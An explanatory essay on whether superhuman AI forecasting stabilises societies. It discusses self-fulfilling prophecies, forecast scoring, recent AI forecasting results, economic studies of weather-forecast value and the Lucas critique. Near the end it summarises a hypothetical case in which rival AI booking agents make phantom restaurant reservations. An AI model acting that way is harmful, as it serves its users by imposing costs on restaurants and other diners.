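# Does superhuman forecasting stabilise societies, or does it undermine itself?

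## Forecasts, feedback and what "stable" means

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of an election, a price, a war or an epidemic can affect what it predicts, because the people involved may hear it, believe it and change what they do. The standard example is a bank run. A bank lends out most of its depositors' money, so it can repay some of them on any given day but never all of them at once. If a rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail, the first depositors to believe it withdraw their savings, others see the queue and join it, and the bank runs out of cash. The bank was sound before the rumour spread, and the forecast came true because depositors acted on it.

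Social scientists use the word reflexivity for this two-way influence between beliefs about a social system and the system itself. The subject is old, but it matters more now that AI systems forecast world events about as well as the best human forecasters, and cheaply enough for anyone to use them. Would a society be more stable than today's if it had plenty of very accurate forecasts and people believed them?

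Some writers expect superhuman forecasting to stabilise societies, because wars, crashes and failed policies often start with somebody's mistake about the future, and better forecasts should mean fewer mistakes. Others think influential forecasts undermine themselves. A forecaster learns from patterns in past behaviour, and once enough people act on the forecast, their behaviour changes and the pattern no longer holds. A third view is that accuracy achieves little until people have some means of acting together, since everyone can foresee a disaster correctly and still fail to avoid it because they can't agree on what to do. Each view could be right about some forecasts, and much of the disagreement is over which kind of forecast is typical.

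### Kinds of forecast, and how to score them

A forecast is public if the people whose behaviour it concerns know about it, and private if they do not. If a bank supervisor privately estimates a 10% chance of a run, the estimate does not affect what depositors do, but reporting it on the evening news might. A private forecast can still change the outcome if the supervisor acts on it, for example by quietly lending the bank cash.

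A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if someone takes a stated action, or does not take it. Governments want these forecasts most, but it is easy to get them wrong by mistaking correlation for causation. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates this with an American election. Suppose a forecaster is asked in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The correct answer may be yes merely because a bad economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win and then persist, which doesn't show whether electing Democrats harms the economy. To isolate the effect of the election, the forecaster has to hold other circumstances fixed, such as the state of the economy before the vote and whether the country is at war, and vary only the result. Ten such yes-or-no circumstances give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. No human team would work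 through them all, but an AI system could do so at a somewhat higher cost.

An accurate forecaster must at least be calibrated, which means that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore describe the aim as sharpness subject to calibration, which means giving probabilities as close to 0% or 100% as the forecaster can while staying calibrated.

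The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that did not as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability given to event i, oᵢ is its outcome and N is the number of events. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and a maximally wrong one scores 1. As a no-information benchmark, LSE's *Who is the better forecaster* (2023) uses a forecaster who answers 50% to everything, and who therefore scores 0.25. Now take someone who gives 70% to a batch of events and is well calibrated. Seven times in ten the event happens and costs (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09; three times in ten it fails to happen and costs 0.7² = 0.49. The average is 0.21. So real knowledge about these events, enough to make a good living from betting on them, moves the score by only 0.04. Small differences in Brier scores deserve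 more respect than they look to.

Neither measure depends on why an event happened, so someone who started the rumour about the bank and forecast the outcome with certainty would get a perfect score of 0.

### Beliefs that make themselves true or false

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He illustrated it with an invented story of a bank run, but applied it mainly to racial discrimination in the United States, where white people who thought African Americans intellectually inferior denied them a decent education and then pointed to the results as evidence. Merton had already described the opposite in 1936, a "suicidal prophecy", which is a belief that leads to behaviour that makes the belief untrue. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) lists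 Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" (1957) among the later names for self-fulfilling prophecy, though Popper's term is broader and covers a prediction's influence on the predicted event in either direction.

Biggs breaks the process into three steps: X believes that Y is p, X therefore does b, and because of b, Y becomes p. For example, a teacher who believes that a pupil is gifted gives the pupil harder material and more encouragement, and as a result the pupil does well. In a bank run, many depositors play the role of X, and each withdrawal makes others more likely to believe the rumour that the bank will fail, and so to withdraw their money too.

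A self-fulfilling belief looks the same from outside as an ordinary correct one, since gifted pupils also do well and insolvent banks also fail. Biggs separates the cases by asking whether the outcome would have been different if the belief had been different. A bank that has lost its money on bad loans fails whatever its depositors think, whereas a sound bank fails only if they think it will. Biggs applies the same test to Merton's main example, asking whether white people would have paid for equal education if they had changed their minds about intelligence and nothing else. He is doubtful, suspecting that the belief in inferiority was more an excuse for hatred and fear than the cause of the bad schools.

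Experiments can sometimes show what would have happened without a forecast. Researchers pick pupils at random, tell their teacher that these pupils have special promise, and compare them with their classmates at the end of the year. Reflexivity can affect even these experiments. The press widely reported the first such findings, and Biggs suggests that teachers in later replications may have grown suspicious when a psychologist arrived with a list of talented children. Nobody can run such an experiment on banks, so economic historians check whether a bank's earlier finances and outside shocks are enough to predict its failure. They attribute whatever these factors don't explain to self-fulfilment, which is weaker evidence because the unexplained part also includes the effects of everything they failed to measure.

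Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think their belief merely reflected the facts. This excludes conventions such as driving on the left in Britain, where each driver knows that the only reason to keep left is that the others do. The condition makes sense for Merton's social pathologies, but it is too narrow for forecasts in general. People might follow a famous AI forecaster knowing that everyone else does too, and its forecasts would still come true. In the broader sense, a self-fulfilling forecast is one that comes true at least partly because people believed it, and a self-defeating forecast is one that fails because people believed it and acted on it. Jonah's prophecy that Nineveh would be destroyed was self-defeating, because the inhabitants repented and the city was spared.

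A forecast can also be self-fulfilling for a while and then stop, so whether it came true can depend on when one checks. Biggs's example is Charles Ponzi, who after the First World War promised investors in Boston a 40% return in 90 days, and soon 50% in 45 days, from a trade in postal coupons he never attempted. He paid earlier investors with money from new ones, and these profits persuaded more people to invest, so the belief in high returns was correct until the money ran out.

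A forecaster who foresees the public's reaction might be able to allow for it and publish a number that is still correct afterwards. The points above don't settle whether this is possible. It depends on whether there is what mathematicians call a fixed point, which here means a forecast that still matches the outcome after people have reacted to it.

### Two slippery words

People who disagree about whether forecasts "stabilise" a society often mean different things by the word. Stability can mean that shocks are rarer and that prices, employment or deaths from famine vary less from year to year. It can also mean that a system returns to its equilibrium after a small disturbance, where an equilibrium is a state in which nobody has reason to change their behaviour, given what the others do. Writers on the far future usually mean persistence, in which the same institutions or values last for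 centuries. The extreme case is lock-in, an event that greatly narrows the range of likely long-run outcomes for a society.

Something can easily be stable in one of these senses and not in another. A country that votes out its government at every other election has large political swings but may keep one constitution for two hundred years. A bank's depositors are normally in equilibrium, since none of them has reason to withdraw, and a minor rumour dies away. A big enough rumour tips them into a different equilibrium, the run, where withdrawing is sensible because everyone else is withdrawing. A bank can have ten quiet years because it is robust or because nothing has yet tested it. A firm equilibrium can also end suddenly. Swedish drivers kept to the left as reliably as British drivers do until 1967, when the government switched all traffic to the right in a day.

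Evidence for one kind of stability may not be evidence for another. If forecasting halved the number of food shortages, life would be more stable in the everyday sense, but that wouldn't show that the same institutions would last a thousand years. People with fewer emergencies to deal with might well have more time to reform them.

"Undermine" is similarly ambiguous. When critics argue that forecasts undermine themselves, they can mean that the forecasts lose accuracy or that society ends up worse off. The forecast about the bank was accurate but ruinous. Jonah's was wrong, but it succeeded as advice because it left Nineveh better off. A forecaster's accuracy record therefore does not show, on its own, how much good the forecasts did.

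### How well AI systems forecast in late 2026

The best AI systems now match the best human forecasters on the kind of question used in forecasting tournaments. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A year earlier, NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025) reported that a system from the British start-up Mantic had come eighth on a set of 60 events, with over 80% of the top human forecasters' average score.

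A Cup has few questions and luck plays a large part in who comes first, so a direct comparison of teams is better evidence. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten Metaculus professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals came out ahead by 0.26 points per question, where 0 would mean that the teams did equally well. The p-value was 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 93 times in 100. Judging by the earlier rounds, a result this close is recent.

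| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

Nearly all of the change came between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The best individual humans are still ahead of the bots. In Wilson's ranking of single forecasters, four professionals finished above every bot, and professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Parity also holds only for good bots, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

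Other measurements give similar results but have different weaknesses. In 2023, LSE found that GPT-4 was much less accurate than a human crowd. By October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better), against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, based on its own benchmark. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, which is a real weakness. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the result, reporting that language models had not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and admits that its sample is small. It also relied on the professionals' large lead in Metaculus's contests, which has since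 disappeared. Its better point is that the Metaculus questions are all short-term.

That matters for any claim about whole societies, because the evidence is weaker beyond short, well-defined questions. About a year before Alexander's article of November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and would not guess how it compared with an average clever person. The institute is now studying the problem in Freeciv, a strategy game in which one can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Forecasts of AI progress have also been poor. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set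 of open problems in mathematics, within the year, and it did.

A bot's entry in a forecasting tournament has almost no effect on an election or a war, because hardly anyone involved reads it. The bots' track records therefore come from forecasts that had almost no influence on events, and we can infer little from them about how accurate the same systems would be if millions of people acted on their answers. In an August 2026 survey of the field, Xu and colleagues list the feedback between deployed forecasts and the outcomes they concern as one of the unsolved problems.

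### How far accuracy can still rise

AI may become much better at forecasting than the best humans, or the best humans may already be close to the limit of what is possible. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that they are close to the limit. They think that in many fields, including forecasting, most of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves, which no amount of intelligence can remove. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

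A 2010 study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues lends this some support. Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on box office receipts. If people with money at stake can barely improve on a simple model, there may be little more that anyone could know about these outcomes in advance.

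Scott Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that sport is a bad guide, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to even out the teams and keep games unpredictable, so that people will pay to watch. Goel, Reeves and colleagues had anticipated this objection and rechecked the games between winning and losing teams, where the markets still had only a small advantage. Alexander's stronger evidence is from politics. In the sports data, the prediction markets beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.04 in Brier score. On Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, professional forecasters beat it by 0.13, so forecasters have much more room to improve on a 50% guess in geopolitics than in football.

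That shows humans have removed a good deal of uncertainty, but not how much more a machine could remove. Alexander estimates this with three rough analogies, on a scale where professional forecasters score about 35 and perfection is 100. If AI improves on the best humans by as much as the markets improved on simple models, it will reach at most 56. If it improves on Samotsvety, an exceptionally strong forecasting team, by as much as Samotsvety improved on earlier superforecasters, it will reach 65. The third analogy, which gives 85, is with chess, where computers can now beat a top player despite a handicap of more than two pawns.

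The chess figure is the hardest to accept. Chess has no chance or hidden information, so only calculation separates a grandmaster from perfect play. The figure may show how far human reasoning falls short, but it can't show how noisy politics is, which is the subject of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. Alexander calls the conversions napkin arithmetic and gives only about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top humans.

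On questions that the best human forecasters now put at 50%, most of the uncertainty would remain even with the best of Alexander's three ideal forecasters. If an event will in fact happen and a market of strong human forecasters gives it a 50% chance, the three would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%. For a calibrated forecaster, that would lower the average Brier score on all questions the market puts at 50% from 0.25 to between 0.23 and 0.19. Alexander is understandably pleased with this gain, and adds that a better forecaster would also be better at designing policies and at noticing dangers nobody had thought to ask about. Some long-range questions may also be less noisy. For example, whether AI will have taken most jobs by 2050 may depend largely on facts about AI and economics that a good enough mind could work out today.

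The results so far are consistent with both sides. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is compatible with AI matching trained humans, as it did in Wilson's two 2026 rounds, and the change from −1.25 to −0.26 is too small to count as a trend. If bots clearly and repeatedly beat the professionals, that would be strong evidence against their argument. Alexander's remark about sport also applies elsewhere. Generals, traders and campaign managers gain from being hard to predict, and they can put more effort into it as forecasters improve, so the share of error that is "irreducible" may depend on who is forecasting.

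## The case that better forecasts stabilise societies

Suppose the optimists about AI forecasting are right, and machines come to predict elections, epidemics and economies far better than any human can. The philosopher William MacAskill gives the most direct argument that societies would then become harder to upset. It takes up a few sentences of Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), his essay on whether anything people do this century could still matter in the very distant future. (Forethought is a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI.)

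MacAskill argues that some causes of history's constant flux could stop, in reply to sceptics who say the flux eventually erases the effects of any one action. One of these causes is that events take rulers by surprise. An advanced AI system could process far more information than today's advisers, model complicated systems more precisely and see further ahead, so people would be much less likely to lose their influence "just by making some mistake". Disease, floods and droughts have also overturned many regimes, and he thinks a technologically advanced society could predict and manage almost all such dangers.

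Better forecasts might prevent political mistakes such as British prime minister Theresa May's decision in April 2017 to call an early election. She was far ahead in the polls and wanted to enlarge her majority, but she lost it in the June vote. With an accurate forecast of the campaign, she would presumably have waited, since the next election wasn't due until 2020.

By stability MacAskill means persistence, and he doesn't offer it as good news. A dictator with excellent forecasts would be stable too. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

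1. Disruptions come largely from surprises and from leaders' errors.
2. Better forecasts reduce both.
3. The people who have the forecasts act on them.
4. Their actions do not create new surprises.

MacAskill states the first two more or less outright. The other two are assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't follow without them.

It is reasonable to blame surprise and error for most upheavals. People in power usually want to keep it and have more resources than anyone else, so when they lose it, something has probably gone against their plans. But plenty of leaders have foreseen their own fall. Polls pointed to John Major's defeat for years before 1997, and he still couldn't prevent it. A small country can likewise predict an invasion by a large neighbour and still lose the war. MacAskill has separate arguments for why conquest and rivalry might also die out, so he doesn't need forecasting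 to prevent every kind of upheaval. How many upheavals forecasting would prevent depends on how many were surprises, like May's, and how many were foreseen, like Major's, and he doesn't try to count them.

### Forecasts on tap

Other writers at Forethought are more hopeful about forecasting. Their *Design sketches* (2026) describes tools they would like someone to build, beginning with "ambient superforecasting", which would let anyone type a question about the future into something like a search engine and get a probability as good as a superforecaster's. Someone might ask how good British AI will be in two years. That is too vague to score, so the system would first turn it into several questions with definite answers. For each one, it would look up how often similar things have happened, search for recent evidence and estimate a probability. It would then explain the results in ordinary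 language, including where the precise questions might miss what the person wanted to know.

A second tool would test plans. The user would describe a situation and a proposed action, and the system would run the scenario hundreds of times, with simulated politicians, firms or armies choosing their moves and an AI "game-master" judging the consequences. The user could then see which outcomes are common and where a small change would have made a big difference. A third tool would use public records to infer why a government or company acted as it did.

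These tools are relevant to two of the premises. They would reduce errors by making good advice cheap, and people would be more likely to act on the advice if it came with the software they already used for work. Another expected benefit is that if many people saw similar analyses, it would be harder for anyone to push a false story or profit from private knowledge. In a separate article on how AI could change what people believe, Forethought suggests that such tools could keep important decision-makers from making "catastrophic unforced errors".

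The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar case in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, arguing that credible superhuman AI advisers could have enabled the world to avoid COVID-19. Much of the advice he imagines consists of conditional forecasts, such as that the vaccine will arrive sooner if the government cancels a particular regulation or replaces a particular official. The advisers' credibility matters because a minister can easily ignore a machine that nobody trusts.

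Forethought acknowledges several difficulties. Language models often fail to detect when a question is outside their competence, and past frequencies help least with new questions, which include some of the most important. Nobody can fully check a scenario about 2030 until that year. The tools would also help schemers, and if accuracy keeps improving with more computing power, the rich could buy better foresight and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

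AI may make the world harder to predict while it makes forecasters better, which is a more serious problem for the stabilising argument. Forethought warns that technological change could become so fast that even the best tools can't keep up. If a forecasting system would halve errors in today's world, but events become twice as erratic, people will get about as many nasty surprises as before. Change may have to slow down once there is little left to invent, as MacAskill can answer, but he also expects AI to cause an explosion of new technology first, and forecasters would have to cope with it.

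It also matters who has the forecasts. MacAskill writes about leaders at the technological frontier, who might foresee things that their opponents don't, whereas Forethought's toolmakers want everyone to have the same foresight. If only the government can foresee a revolt, it has a good chance of preventing it. If the rebels have equally good forecasts, they will avoid hopeless revolts and wait until one would work, so there would be fewer failed revolts but not necessarily fewer successful ones.

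### What accurate weather forecasts are worth

The toolmakers hope to make forecasting in general "as much of a science as weather forecasting is today". Weather is a natural place to look for evidence, because economists have measured whether more accurate weather forecasts reduce harm. The most violent storms tend to be the hardest to predict, so simply comparing well-forecast and badly forecast storms would attribute to poor forecasts some damage that would have happened anyway. The solution is to compare places that had the same weather but different forecasts.

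Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, studied all 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. These storms caused over 70% of the country's direct property damage from environmental hazards in those years. For every county and storm, they reconstructed the official forecast for the last three days before landfall, using 1,000 simulated tracks and wind speeds per forecast. They then compared counties that had similar actual wind and rain but different forecast errors. They adjusted for permanent features of each county, such as its distance from the coast, and for anything that affected a whole state during one hurricane, such as a governor's emergency declaration.

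When forecasters underestimated a hurricane's wind speed by 4 to 6 metres per second, a county suffered about $47 million more damage than with a nearly accurate forecast. When they underestimated it by 8 to 10 metres per second, enough to put the hurricane one or two categories too low, the extra damage was over $220 million. Forecasts can affect damage only through what people do, so this is indirect evidence that people prepare in response to forecasts and that preparing reduces damage.

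Government spending gives more direct evidence. Counties with forecast winds above 30 metres per second received $36 million more in federal money for protective work, such as evacuations and temporary levees, than counties where forecasters expected almost no wind. The difference was only $4 million for counties with forecast winds of 20 to 25 metres per second. The spending records have no dates, so some of this money may have paid for work after the storm. But Molina and Rudik found that the spending didn't rise with forecast errors that nobody could have known about until landfall.

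Damage is only part of the cost, because a county that prepares for a storm that never comes has wasted its money. To count both, Molina and Rudik model an official who sees a forecast and chooses the amount of protection that minimises expected damage plus the cost of protection. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, expected total cost changes with σ as follows:

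d(expected total cost)/dσ = 2σβ

where β is the average increase in damage, including the cost of recovery, for each unit of squared forecast error. The cost of protection drops out of the formula. An official who is already spending the right amount saves about as much in expected damage from the last sandbag as the sandbag cost, so a slightly different amount of protection makes almost no difference to the total. Economists can therefore value a small gain in accuracy without knowing what every household and town hall spent on preparations. In counties with hurricane-force winds β was about $5.5 million, and the average σ was 1.4 metres per second. Multiplying these out (2 × 1.4 × 5.5) gives a saving of roughly $15 million per county and hurricane for each metre per second taken off σ.

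After the disastrous hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, the US government started a programme in 2007 to improve hurricane forecasts. Errors in forecast wind speed had been shrinking by about 0.4% a year, but then began shrinking by about 3% a year. Molina and Rudik estimate that this faster progress has cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19% (23% in the abstract on the NBER website), or about $2 billion per storm. The saving on an average storm is several times the roughly $250 million that the programme spent between 2009 and 2019. The estimated total saving is less certain than the comparisons between counties, because it assumes that without the programme errors would have kept shrinking at the old rate, even though computers and satellites were improving anyway.

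Everyday weather forecasts matter too. In *Fatal Errors*, Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) matched deaths in the continental United States from 2005 to 2017 with the National Weather Service's next-day temperature forecasts, across 13.6 million combinations of county and date. They compared days with similar actual temperatures in the same county and month, and tested whether more people died in the six days from a bad forecast. The table gives the extra deaths per 100,000 people for each degree of error. For comparison, about 2.2 per 100,000 die on an average day.

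| Forecast average temperature | Forecast 1°C too cold | Forecast 1°C too hot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0°C | −0.005 | 0.013 |
| 0–15°C | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 15–30°C | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Above 30°C | 0.073 | 0.002 |

Only three of these effects are statistically significant at the 5% level: those of forecasts that were too hot in freezing weather, too cold on warm days, and too cold on hot days. In each case, people died because the forecast was milder than the weather. On the hottest days, a forecast one degree too cold added deaths equal to about 3% of an average day's total.

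This method works only if forecast errors are close to random once the actual weather is held fixed. Shrader and colleagues argue that they are, because a competent forecaster has already used all the information available the day before, so any remaining error is a surprise. The main risk to the method is that some feature of the day, such as humidity, both kills people and misleads forecasters. Adding humidity, wind and air pollution to the analysis hardly changed the results.

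More accurate forecasts save lives only if falsely mild forecasts lead to more deaths than exaggerated ones prevent by making people careful. The table shows no benefit from exaggeration that would offset the harm from falsely mild forecasts. Shrader and colleagues calculate that halving the typical error would save about 2,200 American lives a year, with a standard error of about 630. Errors are most dangerous on days above 30°C, but nearly all of the lives would be saved on cooler days because only about six days a year are that hot.

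Shrader and colleagues also found that on very hot days, a forecast one degree hotter led people to cut about 40 minutes from their leisure time, even when the actual temperature was the same. The lives saved by halving forecast errors would be worth about $21 billion a year at the value the US government puts on a life. After allowing for the trouble of acting on forecasts, however, the researchers estimate that people would pay only about $2.1 billion for the improvement.

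The kind of accuracy that helps most depends on the decision. In *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) found that an AI weather system with few false alarms worked better where protection was expensive, while a competing forecast worked better where protection was cheap compared with the possible loss. In the hurricane data, overestimating the wind slightly reduced damage, but Molina and Rudik warn against exaggerating on purpose, since false alarms may gradually lead people to stop trusting the warnings.

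This is good evidence that people act on forecasts they trust and that fewer errors mean less harm. It supports MacAskill's point about floods and disease better than his point about leaders' mistakes. Even for weather, extrapolating to superhuman accuracy is risky, because the estimate of 2,200 lives assumes that people would respond to a given forecast just as they do now. Shrader and colleagues acknowledge that a big improvement could change how people use forecasts. They suspect that people would rely on them more, since forecasts already seem to have more effect in counties where they are usually accurate. The true benefit would then be larger than estimated.

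### A storm does not react

The main limit of the weather studies is that a forecast doesn't affect the hurricane. If everyone in Miami boards up their windows, there is less damage, but the wind is just as strong. In Molina and Rudik's model, the storm's strength is fixed before the official decides what to do, and the decision changes only the harm the storm does. Forecasters can therefore keep improving however many people listen to them, because the physics they have learned stays the same.

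The research method also depends on the forecast not affecting the outcome. Both teams held the actual weather fixed and looked at what happened when the forecast was wrong. Nobody can do that with an election or a bank run, because the forecast may change the result. Suppose an AI system that everyone trusted had predicted in April 2017 that Theresa May would lose her majority. She would probably have cancelled the election, and nobody would have found out whether the forecast was right. If she had gone ahead, voters who were counting on a comfortable win for her, or dreading one, might have voted differently.

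This limit casts most doubt on the premise that acting on forecasts creates no new surprises. Voters, investors and governments respond to forecasts and then to one another's responses, so the more people act on forecasts, the harder it is to assume that their actions will leave events as predictable as before. The limit also casts doubt on the premise that better forecasts reduce surprises and errors, because a system that is accurate while few people follow it may become less accurate once many do. The premise that people act on forecasts still holds, at least where a household or an agency can act alone. The limit does not affect the premise that upheavals come largely from surprise and error, which is a question about history that weather data can't answer.

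## The Lucas critique and the case that forecasts undermine themselves

Economists ran into this difficulty when governments began to use forecasts to steer their economies. In the 1960s, many economists believed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation, because the two had moved in opposite directions in the past. This pattern is called the Phillips curve. Forecasters built it into their models, and governments used the models to compare policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that these comparisons were worthless, even if the models' ordinary forecasts were good. Relations found in past data may fail once governments base policy on them, because people change their expectations. Economists now call this the Lucas critique, although Lucas thought most of it was already implicit in the work of Frank Knight, Milton Friedman and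 John Muth.

### A trade-off that disappears with use

Suppose that unemployment, u, follows this equation, with everything in per cent:

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. Unemployment falls below 5% only when inflation is higher than expected. In Lucas's explanation, a seller who can charge more than usual cannot tell at first whether customers want more of that product or all prices are rising. The seller guesses that the increase is partly due to higher demand for the product and produces more.

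For twenty years, inflation stays near 2% and everyone expects 2%. A forecaster who knows nothing about expectations studies the data and finds a simpler equation, which fits perfectly:

u = 6 − 0.5π

According to this equation, 6% inflation would lower unemployment to 3%, so the government raises inflation to 6%. In the first year the forecast is right, since 5 − 0.5(6 − 2) = 3. But once people notice and come to expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%, since 5 − 0.5(6 − 6) = 5, while inflation remains at three times its old rate. If the government then returns inflation to 2% while people still expect 6%, unemployment rises to 7%.

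The 6 in the forecaster's equation was really 5 plus half of expected inflation, which depended on the policy the government was about to change. The forecaster could not have found the mistake from another twenty years of data under the same policy, or from a Brier score or any other measure of past accuracy.

In Lucas's model, the slope of the curve depends on policy as well. When a price is unexpectedly high, sellers attribute a share s of the surprise to demand for their own product:

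s = τ²/(σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general price level and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If the two are equal, s is a half. If the government makes general prices more erratic, so that σ² triples, s falls to a quarter and the same surprise raises output by only half as much. A government that often fools people finds that fooling them achieves less.

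### What survives a change of policy

The standard method assumed that next year's economy depends on this year's, on policy, on chance and on a set of fixed numbers describing how people behave. Lucas objected that these numbers depend on the policy rule. Forecasters can still estimate how they depend on it, but they have to start from things the rule does not change, such as what people want and what their technology can do.

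Lucas's example was a tax credit for companies that buy machinery. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that companies expected any tax change to be permanent. But a temporary credit gives companies a reason to buy before it expires, whereas a permanent one keeps machines a little cheaper indefinitely. Lucas worked out what a profit-seeking company would do if the credit was typically off for five years and then on for one, with a 14% cost of capital and machines that lost 15% of their value a year. The credit's effect on the stock of machinery that companies wanted was about 4.5 times as large as under the permanence assumption. A forecaster needs to understand how companies decide in order to calculate both effects, because a correlation from past credits gives only one number and no way of knowing when it applies.

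Lucas did not claim that societies are unpredictable, and he thought his conclusion was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, since people usually adapt slowly and forecasters adjust their equations after a run of errors. One exception is when a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge. People will keep spending much as before, so a forecast based on their usual response to lower income will go wrong immediately.

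Lucas also thought that forecasters could predict how people would respond to a rule that the government had announced and everybody understood. They could not do this for a string of unexplained decisions, because they would have to guess what people made of each one. He concluded that governments that want to predict their citizens "must take the latter into their confidence". People react to policies even when the government keeps them secret, he argued, and their reactions are easier to predict when they know what the policy is.

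Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, takes up an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas's own method is open to the Lucas critique. The method assumes that people anticipate what the government will do under a given rule, but it treats a change of rule as a complete surprise. Sensible people would also have some idea of how likely such a change was. A complete forecast would therefore have to predict the government's behaviour as well as everyone else's.

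### Goodhart's law and the thermostat problem

People often confuse the Lucas critique with Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when officials try to use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a health ministry notices that good hospitals have short waiting lists and starts to reward short lists. Some hospitals will make it harder to get on the list, so their lists get shorter while patients wait as long as before.

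In that case the measure has stopped tracking what the ministry cares about, so a better measure of waiting would help. In the Phillips curve example, the figures for inflation and unemployment were still accurate, and nobody had gamed them. The relation between them changed because people revised a belief, so a better measure of inflation would not have helped the government. Forecasts can suffer from both problems. If a regulator publishes an AI system's estimate of each bank's chance of failing, banks may try to improve their scores by making the figures that go into the estimate look better, which is Goodhart's law. Lenders may also stop making their own checks on banks with good scores, so that banks start to fail for different reasons than before, which is closer to the problem Lucas described.

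Another difficulty, the thermostat problem, is named after an analogy of Milton Friedman's. In a house with a perfect thermostat, the boiler burns more gas on cold days and the rooms stay at 20°C. Someone who looked only at the records would find no correlation between gas use and room temperature, and might conclude that the boiler does not heat the house.

Central banks can produce the same illusion. Let s be the shock that would push economic growth away from its target if the bank did nothing. The bank's forecast of the shock is f and its error is e, so s = f + e. The bank then changes interest rates by enough to add −f to growth. What remains is

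s − f = (f + e) − f = e

If the bank has used all the available information, its errors are unrelated to its forecasts. Growth is then unrelated to both the bank's actions and the forecasts that guided them, so the better the bank does its job, the more useless its policy and forecasting look in the data. For example, when the bank foresees a slump of three points, it cuts rates by enough to add three points, and growth ends up slightly off target for some reason that nobody foresaw.

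An AI system that learned from these records might conclude that interest rates hardly matter. Its ordinary forecasts would be fine as long as the bank kept responding as before, but its forecast of what would happen if the bank did nothing about the next slump could be badly wrong. To learn how rates affect the economy, it would need cases in which the bank changed them for an unrelated reason, or failed to change them when it should have.

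A 2023 post on Econlib, an economics website, applies the same reasoning to forecasters outside the central bank. If they predict a recession, the Federal Reserve reads the prediction and tries to prevent the recession. Nobody tried to steer the economy this way under the gold standard, so someone who heard about the Californian gold discoveries could have predicted faster growth in 1849 without worrying that the authorities would offset it. The post concludes that economists should be expected to be worse at forecasting now than they were 120 years ago.

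If so, that is partly good news. The central bank prevents the recessions that economists could have foreseen, so those that remain are surprises. Forecasting would then have stabilised the economy while making its own record look poor, and both the optimists of the previous section and the critics of forecasting would be right in this case.

### The same argument about AI

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning from government policy to AI systems in general. The paper calls a system "solipsistic" if its developers train and test it against a world that does not respond to it, such as a fixed body of text or set of exam questions. Its hypothetical example is set in San Francisco in 2027, where rival AI booking systems make phantom reservations to be sure of getting their users a table. Restaurants respond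 by overbooking, and on a busy Friday fully booked restaurants have empty tables, even though each system has done what its designers asked.

They call the underlying problem endogenous non-stationarity. The world is non-stationary if its patterns change over time, and the change is endogenous if the system itself causes it by giving other people and machines a reason to behave differently. They call the result a train-test-deploy gap, the difference between how well a system does on historical data and how well it does once others have reacted to it. The forecasting bots' tournament record comes from the test stage, before others have reacted.

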